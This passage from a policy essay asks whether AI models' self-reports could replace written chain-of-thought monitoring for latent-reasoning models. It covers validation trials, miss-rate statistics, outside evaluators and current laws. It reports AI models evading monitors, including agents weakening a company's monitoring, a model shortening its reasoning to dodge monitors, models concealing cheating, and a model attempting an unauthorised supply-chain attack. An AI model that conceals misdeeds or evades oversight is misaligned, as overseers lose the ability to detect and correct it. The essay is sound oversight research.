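| That the reports remain reliable in real work | Inferred from the gap between tests and use |

The acceptable miss rate for each of these depends on how much harm a miss could cause. A developer could not currently justify giving up written reasoning, because one requirement is that the model can describe a plan it formed silently, and nobody has shown that a latent-reasoning model can do this.

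### Building a record in use

A developer that passed the tests would still need to find out how its model's reports perform in real work, which it could do in stages. No published proposal sets out such a sequence for self-reports, but OpenAI did something similar when it introduced Astra inside the company. It first ran alignment evaluations that could have blocked Astra's use, then restricted its deployment for a period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent.

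The natural first stage is to collect self-reports while the model still writes its reasoning, and to count the disagreements. Suppose investigators confirm 70 misdeeds over a few months. The written reasoning revealed 60, the reports revealed 50, and 40 were in both. The 20 that only the written reasoning revealed matter most, because the developer would have missed them without it. The overlap also lets the developer roughly estimate how many misdeeds went unfound. The reports disclosed two-thirds of the cases known from the reasoning (40 of 60). If they disclose two-thirds of all cases, their 50 implies a total of 75, so both sources missed about five. The true number missed is probably higher, since misdeeds that are hard to spot in one source tend to be hard to spot in the other.

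This stage can make self-reports look better than they are, because a model that has written out its plan can reread it and copy it into the report, which a latent-reasoning model can't do. The developer could delete the written reasoning before asking for the report, but that might make the test too hard, because a latent-reasoning model may still have its silent steps in memory. The developer should therefore also collect reports from runs in which the model reasons silently, and check them against the code and logs. It shouldn't train the model to remove disagreements between its reports and its written reasoning, because the model might learn to make them match by leaving the same things out of both.

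Running both systems during a trial is expensive. Developers want latent reasoning largely to save the computing power that written reasoning uses, and they would save none while running both. A competitor that skipped the trial could offer a cheaper model sooner. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this as a coordination problem, since everyone might benefit from readable designs but each developer fears losing business by keeping them. A delay could also reduce safety. Pachocki sees the need for defences against other AI systems as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, and a trial could postpone those defences. That might justify a shorter trial for a model that does defensive work under close supervision, but it's a weak argument for skipping the trial, because a defensive system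 that conceals its mistakes is dangerous too.

A longer trial can't replace testing with known answers. At the rate used earlier, 1,000 serious misdeeds in 10 million tasks a year, collecting 3,000 misdeeds would take three years even if investigators recognised every one. By then the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model. The trial is useful for revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

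In the next stage, the model would work without written reasoning on low-stakes tasks, meaning those whose results people can check and whose effects they can undo, such as drafting a report from public data. Self-reports that failed there would do little harm, and the developer would learn how people respond to self-reports. Work inside the company doesn't automatically qualify, because the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring were doing internal coding.

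A model also has little to gain by lying about low-stakes work. A year of honest reports about spreadsheets is weak evidence that the same model would report honestly after a chance to disable its monitor. The developer should therefore require new tests before each increase in access, even if the model has a good record.

Before relying on the reports, the developer should publish what would make it go back to written reasoning. The trigger might be one confirmed case in which a report concealed a serious misdeed, or a rise in the miss rate on tests planted among ordinary tasks. The developer should choose the trigger early because it will have more to lose by going back once customers depend on the new design. OpenAI's promise not to accept worse monitoring "beyond a limit" would be much stronger if the company stated the limit. A participant in the forum discussion *What is the right way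 to do a ban on neuralese* (an informal name for latent reasoning) describes a more definite rule: a developer stops scaling up its models once they become too capable for its monitoring methods. It could resume after improving its monitoring or undoing the change that made the model harder to read.

A trigger works only if someone notices that it has been met, and random checks would rarely find a concealed misdeed. If people thoroughly investigated 10,000 of the 10 million tasks each year, they would expect to find one misdeed a year. If the model failed to report 10% of its misdeeds, they would find an unreported one about once in ten years. Most of the warning would have to come from planted tests, which the model might recognise.

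Returning to written reasoning could also be difficult. By then, customers may have built products around the new model's speed and price. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects that large groups of agents might come to communicate in their internal numbers because it is more efficient, and that returning to natural language would then be "a huge cost". *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* notes that training on human text gives models a strong tendency to reason in natural language, and that moving to purely latent reasoning would probably take a lot more training. A developer that has trained its model away from written reasoning may be unable to restore it by changing a setting, so it would need to keep an earlier version ready to use or keep training a version that reasons in writing.

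That version would also be useful for validation. Each new model needs its own validation, because the miss and false-alarm rates of self-reports differ between models and can change with later training. If the new model can't reason in writing, the developer can't repeat the first stage and would have to rely on planted flaws, predictions and internal evidence. Training two versions of every leading model would use up some or all of the savings from latent reasoning. A smaller version might be affordable, but its reports could fail in different ways from the large one's. A developer might reasonably skip some tests after a minor update, provided it had said in advance what counts as minor. A change in the number of loops, or in the training that shapes the reports, should not count as minor.

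### Could self-reports ever be enough?

Some people would reject self-reports as a sole safeguard however well they performed in tests. A report contains only what the model chooses to disclose, so it is least informative when the model intends to deceive. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) argues that if latent reasoning keeps growing, monitoring will need signals that a model doesn't produce voluntarily, and that developers should build architectures that supply them. On this view, more tests don't help, because they show only how the model reports when it is cooperating or thinks it is being tested.

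The best reply is that written reasoning is becoming voluntary too. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI reported that Astra, when aware of a monitor, could shorten its reasoning disproportionately to evade monitors that saw only that reasoning. If developers may rely on written reasoning even though it is imperfect and partly voluntary, it seems arbitrary to rule out self-reports regardless of their record. But Korbak also found no evidence of successful evasion on tasks that Astra couldn't do without written reasoning. The model has to write out its reasoning to do those tasks, but nothing similar forces it to report honestly. The case against relying on self-reports alone is therefore convincing for work where one concealed act could do great harm. Self-reports might be enough for work that people can easily check and undo, but mainly because so little depends on them there.

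On a more moderate view, self-reports can be enough as one layer among several, because no single safeguard then needs an extremely low miss rate. A monitor could read the agent's actions, a probe could watch the network's internal numbers, simple blocks could prevent known kinds of cheating, and the self-report might catch what they missed. Pachocki hopes for a similar combination that still includes written reasoning. Self-reports also take few resources to produce and can help investigators find the right place in a long record of work.

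Among these layers, monitors of actions and simple blocks can catch harmful acts, but they reveal little about a model's intentions. Without written reasoning, only the self-report and the internal probe address intentions directly, and the probe may not be ready. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September 2026 that within a year, methods based on a network's internals would match or beat monitoring of written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that they would work well so soon, and added that they could also do better because written reasoning had lost nearly all its value. A developer that takes the layered view should have to test the remaining safeguards together, with the written reasoning removed, and show how often a model with a reason to hide something gets past all of them. If it can do that, the layered approach is the most defensible way to use self-reports.

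Others question how much a developer would lose by giving up written reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) considers whether models reason mainly through the text, mainly through internal states, or through extra computation in whatever form. Wang judges that the evidence best supports internal states, with the text as a partial interface to them. In some models, the internal states show whether an answer will be right before the text has fully stated the reasoning. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit of written steps even when meaningless filler replaces them. If the text is only a partial account of the reasoning, a developer might learn more by studying the internal states.

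Some experimental evidence supports this view. Ferreira and colleagues found that their small silent models were not always harder to monitor. They also cite an experiment in which a probe on the silent steps of a Coconut-style model detected planted bad reasoning even when the output looked harmless. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* found no sign that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, though the models also differed in training.

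Latent designs might even make monitoring easier. Silent steps look different from answers, so training a model to give attractive answers might affect them less than it affects written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some silent steps for monitoring and training them for that purpose. There is little evidence for either idea, and a model trained this way could learn to produce silent steps that satisfy the monitor without informing it, as can happen with written reasoning.

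The main reply to this position is that a partial account can still contain what a monitor needs. In the sabotage tests described earlier, monitors missed far more bad cases when they couldn't see the reasoning. Wang is arguing about what scientists should study, and accepts that written reasoning is easier to monitor when harmful behaviour requires complex, step-by-step computation. Those are the cases in which Schulz's safety case uses written reasoning.

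The study of looped models also found a loss of monitorability when a single model ran more loops. The model was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, which normally runs four loops. The researchers gave it a suggested answer and told it not to reveal what had influenced it. When the number of loops rose from four to eight, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five kinds of task showed no such decline. Differences in accuracy or reasoning length did not fully explain the drop. On some tasks, then, extra silent computation can make a model harder to monitor when it has been told to hide something, even if looped models as a group look no worse than ordinary ones.

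## Who should judge whether the evidence is enough?

At present, the developer would decide whether test results for its model's self-reports justify giving up written reasoning. OpenAI, for example, decided that it could release Astra despite the fall in monitorability. It has also promised to respect a limit on how far monitoring can decline, but it gave no figure, so it will decide when that limit has been passed.

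Independent evaluators, government institutes, regulators or courts could take over some or all of the decision. A good judge would need access to the evidence, the competence to interpret it, independence from the developer, and the power to stop a release. Three reviews from 2026 show how hard it is to meet all four requirements at once. All three dealt with evidence about whether a model was safe or could be monitored, though none was about replacing written reasoning with self-reports.

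### Redwood's review of a training mistake

Before OpenAI published its analysis of the accidental grading described earlier, it sent a draft to Redwood. The question was whether the models had learned to leave things out of their written reasoning because automated graders could see it.

The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the mistake would otherwise have caused. OpenAI had shown that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

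These results made a large effect unlikely, but they could not rule out a narrow one. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then, the penalty would apply in 15 episodes in a million. (Redwood's own figure, 150 in a million, appears to be an arithmetical slip.) Such a rare penalty would hardly change the average scores, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Its monitorability score might not change either, because the rest of its reasoning would be as readable as before. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of this kind at about 3%.

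Whether such weak pressure could matter depends partly on how much training there was. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, of which up to 1.5 billion could have been affected. OpenAI knows the true figure but treats it as commercially sensitive, and the reviewer called the scale of training the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer the suppressed-goal scenario was unlikely, but they could not share their reasons.

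OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but the reviewer's verdict still depended on how far a reader trusted OpenAI. The reviewer thought the analysis was very reasonable if the remaining gaps were harmless, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively.

A judge of self-reports would face similar gaps. A developer might want to keep secret how it trained its model to report, how much of that training resembled the tests, and how many versions failed before one passed. The judge would need the right to demand this information, which a reviewer who works by invitation doesn't have. Redwood criticized OpenAI frankly, but it also used its review to offer the same service to other AI companies, and a reviewer who hopes for more invitations has some reason to be gentle.

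### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment in July 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

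If a judge accepts a developer's self-reports only because the developer's model can't do much harm, the judge has to review that decision whenever the model becomes more capable.

Anthropic gave METR a fuller version of its risk report than it gave the public. Examples in that version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert who relied on the public version would therefore have been too optimistic. Publishing test results is useful, but the evidence still needs to be judged by someone who can also see what the developer didn't publish.

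Jurkovic and colleagues had no other evidence from inside the company, and they described this review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments. The veto is still a weakness, because readers may never learn of a review that a company blocks.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic several times but had no power to make the company act. METR's main objection in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was that the models might be capable of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. That objection would be much more serious for a model that did all its reasoning silently. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the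 February 2026 report, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

The dispute about automated research continued in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which the company had written itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but if it also decides whether its models have crossed that threshold, it controls both the standard and the judgement.

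The evidence available also depends on when the judge has to decide. In its review of Anthropic's account of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR was right to count this evidence, but a judge who has to decide before release won't have it.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), in October Anthropic let six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does. It also gave them company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

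Secrecy becomes a bigger problem as evaluators get more access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that, apart from stated exceptions, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers of the later assessment have to trust METR much more.

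### AISI's unfinished tests of Astra

In the measurements given earlier, the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on answering questions, not on long tasks with software tools.

OpenAI gives outside users summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the full text. AISI had intended to monitor such summaries in its own cyber evaluations, but it found that up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. An evaluator that depends on what a company's product supplies can lose its evidence even if nobody decides to withhold it.

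AISI could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it did not directly test whether Astra succeeds in evading it and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. OpenAI reported these limits in full and released the model.

AISI was right not to go beyond its evidence, but the arrangement was weak because OpenAI could release the model whether AISI had found no problem or had not finished looking. Delays in testing therefore help the developer. If an unfinished test counted as a reason to wait, the developer would have an incentive to give evaluators enough time.

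AISI has the competence to judge self-reports and has already tested some. When models had cheated in its evaluations, it asked them whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. AISI found that they did not consistently admit attempted cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. It concluded that asking the model was not a reliable way to detect cheating. A judge that tests dangerous models also needs strong security, because even expert evaluators can cause incidents. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) during AISI's testing.

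### How the candidates compare

The table gives a rough assessment of each candidate as things stand in late 2026.

| Judge | Access | Competence | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | High | None | Complete, but using it costs the developer money |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the developer grants | High, with few staff | Partial | None |
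| Government institutes | Mostly by agreement, sometimes too brief | High in a few countries | Good, though governments have interests of their own | Usually none |
| Regulators | As much as the law allows them to demand | Often limited at first | Good, unless industry gains too much influence | Depends on the law |
| Courts | Broad, but usually after harm or a dispute | Dependent on expert witnesses | High | Real, but slow |

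The developer knows its model best, and a conscientious one can find mistakes that outsiders would miss. OpenAI found its accidental grading by building a system to search its past training runs. But a developer also earns money from releasing the model, and it can rewrite its own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin's objection that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be necessary, but outsiders can't rely on a limit that the developer may relax when it becomes expensive.

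Supervision within the company helps only if someone uses it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model's comments may point to a gap in an argument, but they are weak evidence about whether the model can be trusted.

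Even a completely honest developer, when training a model to report on itself, may choose methods, examples or versions that do well on the tests its staff know about. An outside body could plant its own flaws and keep them secret until the final test. It would then tell the developer the model's miss rate but not the cases, and write new cases for the next model. The risk of fitting the model to known tests is a strong reason to give the final validation to outsiders.

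Courts could test a developer's claims under oath, but they usually become involved after something has gone wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) start from the incidents of summer 2026, including the Hugging Face attack. They argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Legal responsibility often depends on what someone intended or could have foreseen. In a case about an AI agent, the agent's reasoning may be the best evidence of what it was trying to do and what its developer could have noticed.

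The investigation of that attack shows what evidence a court might have. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer could either. If that model had reasoned silently, the investigators would have had no written reasoning from it and no way to ask it for a self-report. A developer that relies on self-reports should therefore collect them at the time, store them where the model can't change them, and keep a working copy of every model it has used for serious work.

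No candidate does well on everything, so the most plausible arrangement divides the work. Independent evaluators or a government institute would run the tests, a regulator with legal power would decide whether the model may be released, and courts would hear challenges and punish false statements. The developer would supply the evidence but would no longer decide alone whether it was enough.

### What the rules require now

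The European Union has the rule closest to this question. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The reports that Constantin describes go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The code gives a chain of thought that is less legible to people as an example of information the AI Office may need, because legibility affects how well safeguards work.

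The code sets no minimum level of legibility and leaves each developer to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. After release, developers generally have to give some independent evaluators access to a model's chain of thought "if available", but a model that reasons silently would have none. The AI Act gives the Commission power to restrict or recall a model, but there is no standard for deciding when a loss of legibility justifies doing so.

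California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That would cover some dishonest self-reports. But a developer can only report deception it has discovered, and it would discover less without written reasoning. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a court could examine a developer's public claim that its model's self-reports were an adequate safeguard.

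New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue over $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits would give outsiders regular access by right, which is an important improvement on access by invitation. But if the audit standard is the developer's own framework, the auditor might confirm that the developer kept its promise about self-reports without asking whether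 the promise was strict enough.

None of these four sets of rules appears to include a minimum standard for readable reasoning or specify how accurate self-reports must be before a developer relies on them. A company could probably give up written reasoning and still comply with all four, as long as it made the required disclosures and followed its own published framework.

### Proposals for an outside judge

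Some of the strongest calls for outside enforcement come from people inside the companies. Pachocki wants voluntary policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to develop into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Pachocki suggests independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars, but doesn't choose between them or say how high the bars should be. The choice of enforcer matters because an auditor hired by the developer and a government agency differ greatly in their power to refuse permission to continue.

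In September 2026, Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Access to training is especially relevant to self-reports, because it lets an evaluator check whether the developer rewarded the model for honest admissions or only for reassuring reports.

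Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has the authority of the state, while Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably require it to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

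Gyges is right about authority, since METR's reviews can inform a decision but cannot replace a regulator's power to make one. The objection about independence is also serious, but METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic would not have wanted, which suggests that its reviews are worth having.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs, and would let the government block risky training. A company could then no longer end the arrangement when it liked, which would remove much of the weakness Gyges identified, though exactly how much would depend on the law's details.

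Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes criticism from Calvin, who called this sort of requirement an "enormously high bar" and objected that the bill would also override significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

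For a model without written reasoning, such a test would wrongly put the burden of proof on the government. It would have to prove that the model was about to cause a catastrophe, when its complaint was that nobody could tell what the model intended. Less readable models would therefore be harder to block. A better law would require the developer to show that the model's self-reports met the standard, and would treat missing evidence as a failure to do so.

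### Capture, secrecy and too few experts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that leading companies will help write rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. A requirement to validate self-reports could have this effect, because thousands of test cases and a second version of the model that reasons in writing would cost a small developer a much larger share of its budget.

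Lawmakers could reduce the danger by applying the requirement only to models capable of serious harm and by paying for shared tests that any developer can use. They should also guard against capture by the companies under review. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, a strict evaluator may lose work to a lenient one. A public body could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from an industry levy. The risk of capture is a good reason to design the rules carefully, but leaving the decision with the developer would give the industry complete control.

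Trade secrecy is a more practical obstacle. The scale of OpenAI's training and much of the evidence in METR's November assessment would interest competitors, and some of it might help them build dangerous models sooner. Confidential access deals with part of this. Redwood's reporting proposal, for example, would let outsiders verify claims about a model's design by interviewing staff, without seeing the design. An evaluator could also see everything but publish only its verdict and a statement of whether the redactions mattered.

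The public would then have to trust the evaluator, so the law should limit what a company may redact. Publishing the miss rate of a model's self-reports, the number of tests and the number of failed attempts would reveal little about how to build the model, so a developer would have no good commercial reason to hide them.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve quickly. Few people understand both the inside of a frontier model and the statistics of rare failures, and many of them work for AI companies or know people who do. Strict independence rules would exclude some of the best evaluators, but loose ones would let people evaluate their friends' work. Using two evaluators with different ties and publishing those ties would be a reasonable compromise for now. Standard tests would also help, because running a good test takes less expertise than inventing one. In October, AISI began working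 with industry and others on technical best practice for frontier developers, and validating self-reports would fit naturally into that work.

If there are too few experts to judge every model, the regulator can ask developers to wait before replacing written reasoning. Keeping it for longer has a drawback, but evaluators already know how to read it.

### Who sets the tolerated failure rate?

Evaluators can measure how often self-reports fail, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how many failures other people should have to accept. In the earlier example of 1,000 serious misdeeds a year, engineers can estimate the cost of reducing the number that go undetected from ten to one. Whether catching the other nine is worth that cost depends on what harm they do and to whom.

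The required confidence level is also a choice about risk. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test cases with no misses at 95% confidence, and about 4,600 at 99%. A developer that accepts the lower level runs about 1,600 fewer tests, while the public bears a greater risk that the true miss rate is too high.

Words such as "low" can obscure these choices. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from misalignment was low in July 2026, but someone living near a hospital whose systems an agent might damage could reasonably ask what that risk was being compared with. Similarly, Redwood estimated that OpenAI had removed 80% of the added concern, but this didn't establish whether the remaining 20% was acceptable. Redwood could advise on that question, but only OpenAI decided it.

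There are reasonable arguments for letting developers set the tolerable rate of undetected misdeeds. They know the costs and can change the figure quickly as tests improve, whereas a number fixed in law could be wrong for years. A single figure might also encourage developers to design models that pass the test and do badly elsewhere. But a concealed misdeed could harm many people who are not the developers' customers, and each developer sees only its own share of the risk. If ten developers each tolerate one undetected misdeed a year, the public is exposed to ten a year.

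Britain faced a similar question about nuclear power. After a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B power station, the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988. It invited comments and revised the document in 1992. The document suggested that the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public from any large industrial plant was one in 10,000 a year, and that a risk of one in a million a year was broadly acceptable. Engineers still had to work out whether a particular plant met these levels, but they did not have to decide alone what the public should tolerate.

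A legislature or regulator could do the same for AI. After hearing from people outside the industry, it would decide how many undetected serious misdeeds to tolerate, with lower limits for worse harms. Evaluators would turn those limits into acceptable miss rates and tests, and revise the tests as models changed. The estimates would be much less certain than those for a power station, because nobody yet knows how often models commit serious misdeeds or how often they would conceal one. The regulator should therefore publish its assumptions and require a larger margin of safety where the evidence is weak.

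Until a public body does this, a developer that plans to rely on self-reports could publish its own figure before testing begins, along with how many undetected misdeeds it expects that figure to allow each year. Customers, regulators and people who might be harmed could object while the developer still has a version of the model that reasons in writing.
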